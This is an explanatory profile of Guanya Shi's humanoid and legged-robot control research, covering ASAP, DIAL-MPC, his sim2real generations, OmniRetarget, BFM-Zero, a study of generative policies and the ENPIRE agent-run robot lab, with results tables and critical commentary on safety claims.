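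Gao and colleagues first tested the method between simulators. They trained policies in Isaac Gym and used two other simulators, Isaac Sim and Genesis, as stand-ins for the real world. The methods they compared included system identification, which tunes physical parameters such as mass, and a network that predicted the residual dynamics directly. Errors below are average differences in body position, in millimeters.

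| Method | Replay error after 1 second, Isaac Sim | Tracking error on hard motions, Isaac Sim | Tracking error on hard motions, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 | 148 | 175 |
| System identification | 77.6 | 165 | 186 |
| Residual dynamics | 68.1 | 137 | 190 |
| ASAP | 37.9 | 129 | 129 |

The residual-dynamics policies also completed only two thirds of the hard motions in Isaac Sim, while ASAP completed all of them. This supports Shi's doubts about using such networks for humanoids. On motions of medium difficulty in Isaac Sim, ASAP's advantage over no correction was only 2 mm. The team also tested whether adding random noise to the commands during training would help as much. The noise reduced the error, but by less than the learned correction did.

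Gao and colleagues could not train the correction for all 23 joints on the real robot, a 1.35-meter Unitree G1. That would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but the fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. They instead used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. Their simulator tests had shown the largest mismatch at the ankle, and the G1's ankles have a mechanical linkage that is hard to simulate.

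With the ankle correction, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James that was not in the correction's training data. The real-robot tests compared ASAP only with the original policy, so they show that the extra training helped, but not that ASAP beats the other methods outside simulation. The method also needs a motion-capture room. Its tests measure how accurately the robot moves, but set no limits on what it does when a movement goes wrong.

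### DIAL-MPC

The lab has also worked on controllers that need no training. Xue, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced one, DIAL-MPC, in *Full-Order Sampling-Based MPC for Torque-Level Locomotion Control via Diffusion-Style Annealing*, a finalist for the best paper award at ICRA 2025. It is a form of model predictive control. Earlier controllers of this type usually planned with a simplified robot, such as a single rigid block, because a full model took too long to compute. DIAL-MPC simulates every joint. It tries many random variations of a plan in parallel, shifts the plan toward those that score best and repeats the process with smaller variations, much as an image generator removes noise in stages. The method did 50% better than reinforcement-learning policies on difficult climbing tasks, and a real four-legged robot used it to jump precisely while carrying a load. According to Shi, its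 drawbacks are that it is slow and needs an estimate of the robot's full state, which a trained policy can do without. A later comparison by other researchers, *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), also found it slow. When a four-legged robot was told to walk at 1.5 m/s, DIAL-MPC came closest, at 1.32 m/s, but took about four times as long to compute as the researchers' own methods. A theorem shows that, with unlimited samples, each round of DIAL-MPC moves the plan uphill on a smoothed version of the score. This explains why the search works, but it does not guarantee that the robot stays upright.

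## What is he working on now, and what does he say about safety?

Shi sorts robot control, including much of his lab's work, into numbered generations of sim2real, from 1.0 to 4.0. He presented the scheme in a June 2025 talk at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and returned to it at the end of *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford.

### Sim2real 1.0 to 4.0

Many labs teach robot arms by having people steer them and training a network to copy the recorded commands. In the CVPR talk, Shi calls this promising but says it can't teach fast whole-body movement. Nobody can steer a humanoid through a basketball jump shot, and even a skilled player can't list the joint angles the shot requires. In a simulator, a policy can find the commands by trial and error instead.

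| Generation | Model of the robot | When the robot's actions are worked out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Simplified, such as a pendulum or a single rigid block | During the run, by MPC | Earlier legged robots |
| 2.0 | Full physics simulator | In advance, by RL | H2O |
| 3.0 | Simulator corrected with real data | In advance, by RL with built-in structure | ASAP |
| 4.0 | Better models, such as learned simulators | Both in advance and during the run | Mostly still to come |

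DIAL-MPC, which uses a full simulator to plan as it runs, counts as 1.5. Shi finds it fascinating that 1.0 works without prior training. He added "but also foolish" in 2025 and softened it to "but also strange" in 2026.

His main criticisms are of 2.0. He says the sim2real gap is large and hard to measure, and that researchers spend a lot of time adjusting rewards and randomization by hand. He also says RL makes poor use of known physics and needs a great deal of practice. On the same slide, he calls the method "unsafe", without elaborating, and describes its policies as "frozen in test time". A robot with a frozen policy that slips on an unfamiliar floor will probably keep slipping the same way.

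Generation 3.0 is his answer to two of these problems. Real data narrow the gap, as in ASAP, and structure makes it harder for RL to exploit flaws in the simulator. His example of structure is FALCON, in which a humanoid pulls and carries heavy things. Its legs and arms have separate policies, each with its own reward, that are trained together. To move toward 4.0, he suggests combining a trained policy with calculations at run time. One of his examples is the safety filter in Agile But Safe.

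The Stanford slides don't repeat the list of faults. Apart from the title of Agile But Safe, they use the word "safe" only to describe an advantage of simulated data. The two talks are compatible because training in a simulator is safe but doesn't make the finished policy safe on a real robot.

### Robust and adaptive control

The lecture also connects these training methods to older ideas in control theory. Shi writes a simulator as

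x_{t+1} = f_sim(x_t, u_t, e)

where x is the robot's state, u is the command and e stands for physical quantities that the engineer doesn't know exactly, such as mass and friction. Domain randomization keeps changing e and trains one policy π(x) to cope with every value. "Essentially, robust control!" says the slide. In *learning to adapt*, the policy π(x, e) also receives e and can act differently for each value, which he calls "Essentially, adaptive control!" A real robot can't read off e, so a student policy has to learn the same behavior from recent measurements, as in OmniH2O.

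Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot hand holds a load of between 10 and 30 newtons and pushes up harder the further it sags. A robust controller has to allow for the heaviest load, so keeping the sag within 1 cm takes a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per meter. An adaptive controller estimates the weight and pushes up by that amount, so only the error in the estimate causes sag. If the estimate is within 3 newtons, a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter is enough, and the hand is much gentler when it bumps into something.

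Both calculations cover the worst case. RL with domain randomization normally maximizes the average reward over the sampled values of e, so a policy can score well and still fall when low friction coincides with a weak motor. Shi's comparison is right about the problem the two fields are trying to solve, but domain randomization lacks the proof that typically comes with robust control.

Randomizing e also can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Shi calls a missing effect a non-parametric mismatch, and his examples include the wind in Neural-Fly. He calls a wrong value for friction a parametric mismatch.

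### Amazon and OmniRetarget

Shi has done some of his recent humanoid research in his post on Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics team (FAR). In his Stanford slides, he marks three humanoid projects as work done there and recommends holosoma, the team's open-source software for retargeting human motion, training policies and running them on robots.

One of the three projects is *OmniRetarget* (2025), by Yang, Huang and colleagues. Shi is one of six people labeled "Amazon FAR team co-lead" in a footnote. The others include the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel and Karen Liu of Stanford. The three first authors did the work as Amazon interns.

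The project addresses a common problem in retargeting, which Lujie Yang describes in an interview with the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*. The Unitree G1 humanoid is about 1.3 m tall, and a human demonstrator might be 1.8 m. Existing methods typically shrink the positions of the person's joints to the robot's size, but the objects stay the same size. If the person holds a 40 cm box, each hand is 20 cm from its center. Shrinking that distance in proportion to height gives 14.4 cm, which puts each of the robot's hands more than 5 cm inside the box.

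OmniRetarget instead preserves the position of each body part relative to what is around it. It builds an *interaction mesh*, a web of lines that joins points on the body to each other and to points on nearby objects and the ground. For each point p_i, it computes

L(p_i) = p_i − (average position of the points joined to p_i)

It then searches for the robot pose that keeps these values as close as possible to the human's, with a small penalty for jumping away from the previous pose. Nothing may overlap, the joints must stay within their range and speed limits, and a planted foot must not slide.

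In the box example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the hand is joined to three points on the side of the box, at 20 cm, and to an elbow at 28 cm. The average of those four positions is 22 cm, so L is −2 cm. The robot's shorter arm puts its elbow at 25 cm, which lowers the average to 21.25 cm. Keeping L at −2 cm would put the hand at 19.25 cm, less than 1 cm inside the box, and the rule against overlap moves it back to the surface. The box has more points than the arm, so it largely determines where the hand goes. This is why Yang and colleagues sample objects more densely than bodies.

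They released about 8.4 hours of converted motion: 4.6 hours without objects, 2.8 hours of box carrying and 1 hour of climbing and other terrain. The program can also produce many variants from one recording by solving the same problem again with a wider box or a higher platform. Policies trained on all the variants succeeded in 79% of simulated tests, compared with 82% on the original motions alone.

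The team compared OmniRetarget with three other open-source methods. They trained policies on 39 difficult motions, using the same settings for each method, and tested the policies in simulation.

| Method | Time with overlaps, box motions (%) | Deepest overlap, box motions (cm) | Policy success, boxes (%) | Policy success, terrain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHC | 68 | 5.1 | 71 | 53 |
| GMR | 83 | 8.5 | 51 | 79 |
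| VideoMimic | 60 | 7.5 | 4 | 52 |
| OmniRetarget | under 1 | 1.3 | 82 | 95 |

A small overlap remains because the program approximates the exact rules with simpler ones as it searches. On motions without objects or terrain, OmniRetarget's policies and those trained on an existing dataset from Unitree, the robot's maker, both succeeded 100% of the time. This suggests the benefit comes mainly from preserving contacts.

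Cleaner motions also simplified the training. Earlier projects added many reward terms to make up for sliding feet and similar faults. Yang and colleagues used five, with weights taken unchanged from another project:

- follow the reference motion of the body
- move the object as in the reference, if there is one
- avoid abrupt changes in the commands
- stay within the joint limits
- avoid hitting its own body

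In one 30-second sequence, a real G1 robot carried a 4.6 kg chair to a platform, stepped on the chair to climb up, jumped off and rolled. It also climbed a platform 0.9 m high, about 70% of its own height. It completed a backflip off a wall in all five attempts, after the team loosened the accuracy requirements for that motion in training. Five successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 40%.

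These policies receive the reference motion and the robot's measurements of its own body but no camera images, so the robot can't see that someone has moved the chair or is standing in the way. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), another of the three Amazon projects, adds vision. Yang also points out that OmniRetarget can't detect errors in the original recording, such as a hand on the wrong side of an object.

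The paper won two awards at ICRA 2026 in Vienna, for the best paper of the conference and the best paper on manipulation and locomotion. Judges for the conference award consider technical merit, originality, potential impact, and the clarity of the paper and talk, according to Stanford Robotics Center's *Allison Okamura, Somil Bansal, Karen Liu, and Mac Schwager are Recognized*.

### BFM-Zero

With OmniRetarget, each climbing motion still needed its own policy. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy for the G1 that receives its task at run time. Shi and Matteo Pirotta of Meta were the two senior advisers. The policy receives the task as an extra input, a list of numbers, z, which the team calls a prompt. It can represent a pose to reach, a motion to follow or a reward to maximize.

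To make this possible, two networks, F and B, learn to predict where the robot will go. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the robot will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows prompt z. Sooner visits count for more, and the estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The future reward is a sum over states of how often the robot visits each one times the reward there. When a user supplies a new reward r(s), the system can therefore compute the prompt directly from stored states:

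z = average of r(s)B(s)

The predicted future reward is then F(s, a, z)·z. The policy was trained to maximize this quantity for many values of z, so it needs no further training. For a pose, the prompt is B(pose). Rewards can also be added. When a reward for walking backward was added to one for raising the arms, the robot did both.

Training takes place in simulation and uses 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. The policy maximizes the sum of three terms: the predicted reward, a term for human-like movement, and a penalty for risks to the hardware, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Li and colleagues describe the penalties as imposing "safety and physical feasibility constraints", but the policy may still incur a penalty if the other two terms increase enough to outweigh it.

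The prompt for a reward also depends on which stored states go into the average, so the same request can produce different behavior each time. For one of the two rewards the team examined closely, a few of the behaviors scored very poorly. The policy scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealized version with full information and no domain randomization, but only 2% worse at following motions.

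The tests on the real robot were mostly qualitative. The G1 kept its balance after kicks and hard pushes, and when someone pulled it to the ground, it got up and returned to its pose. The team also attached a 4 kg weight to its torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original prompt, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. The team then searched for a better prompt, without changing the network, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. This partly addresses Shi's complaint about frozen policies. Li and colleagues say the robot still needs to adapt better during use, and that what it can do depends on the motions in its training data.

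### Why generative policies succeed

Shi has also returned to training robots to copy recorded commands, an approach he had set aside in his work on agile movement. In 2026 he co-authored a dataset of more than 3,500 hours of robots under human control, which the LeCAR Lab calls the largest of its kind so far. Many policies trained on such data are *generative*, meaning they start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps. Older *regression* policies compute an action directly.

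*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), for which Shi was one of four senior advisers, tested the usual explanation for the success of generative policies. According to that explanation, they cope better when people solve the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a regression policy may learn the average and hit the obstacle. Pan and colleagues compared both kinds of policy on 28 standard benchmarks using the same network designs, which earlier comparisons often had not done. Generative policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

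The team also looked for signs that the generative policies had learned several distinct solutions. In a task where a robot can push a T-shaped block from either side, they sampled many actions from a state where both sides are equally good, and all the samples went to the same side. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples barely hurt performance. On Tool-Hang, a precision task, success fell from 80% to 76%.

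In another test, the team removed the variety from the training data by recording a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. The generative policy still scored higher, 72% to 64%, and Pan and colleagues conclude that variety can't explain its whole advantage. With the original human data the scores were 78% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. They call this narrowing slight, but variety may explain more of the advantage than they suggest.

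To find out what does help, they built a policy with only two steps. The network π first makes a guess, a₀, from the observation o, and then corrects it:

a₀ = π(o, 0)

a = π(o, 0.9a₀)

In training, the second step receives 90% of the expert's action plus a little random noise and has to recover the expert's action, so it learns to correct a slightly wrong guess. On the hardest of four sets of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, this policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the generative policy and 78.0% for the better of two regression policies. It needed both the noise and the second step to perform this well. It runs the network twice per action, while the generative policy ran it nine times in most of the tests.

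Pan and colleagues also estimated each policy's Lipschitz constant, a quantity used in Neural-Lander, to test whether generative policies perform better because they can switch more sharply between actions. The regression policies had the higher values, 0.90 against 0.45 on the block-pushing task, which is evidence against that explanation.

### ENPIRE

In *ENPIRE*, AI coding agents take over part of the researcher's job. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA, CMU and Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent. Shi advised the project with Yuke Zhu and Linxi Fan of NVIDIA.

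The agents first write programs that reset the task after each attempt, check whether the attempt succeeded and keep the arms within set limits. People provide examples and feedback at this stage, and the programs are then locked. After that, each agent reads papers, changes the training code, tries the new policy on its robot and studies the results. The agents share their code and can copy whatever works at other stations.

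The paper reports a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing the T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded 40% of the time would reach 99% in nine attempts, because 0.6⁹ is about 0.01. The attempts are not independent, since each retry starts from whatever the last failure left behind, and Xiao and colleagues argue that the robot's ability to recover matters in practice. But it is hard to tell from the 99% figure how often the first attempt works, which matters more when a failure could break something.

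Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to solve the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but the agents' use of AI models grew faster than the time fell. When the agents had to solve the block task with hand-written rules instead of trained networks, all three tested agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

The agents work without human approval for each step and have unrestricted internet access, and the robots run unattended. If an arm leaves its permitted range, the attempt ends and the station resets. The grippers also have a force limit, so a bad contact makes them stall instead of breaking something. These protections depend on the limits being right and on the agents being unable to change them. They don't depend on how good the learned policy is, unlike the safeguard in Agile But Safe, which relies on a network to predict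 collisions. They suit arms fixed to a table better than a humanoid, which can fall over even when every motor stays within its limits.

### How he describes his work

Shi lists formal guarantees as a goal on his CMU profile but not on his 2026 homepage, where he says he develops "reliable, adaptive, and efficient" methods for "generalist robots with agility".

The new wording fits his recent papers better, since OmniRetarget, BFM-Zero and ENPIRE rely on tests rather than stability proofs. But he hasn't necessarily given up the older goal. The CMU Robotics Institute already had the profile text in June 2024, so he may not have updated it. In June 2026 the LeCAR Lab still promised on its research page to protect against catastrophic failures "with guarantees" and to make RL more interpretable and safe.

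Neither his profile, his homepage nor the slides of his two talks mention wider risks from AI, the alignment of AI systems or regulation.
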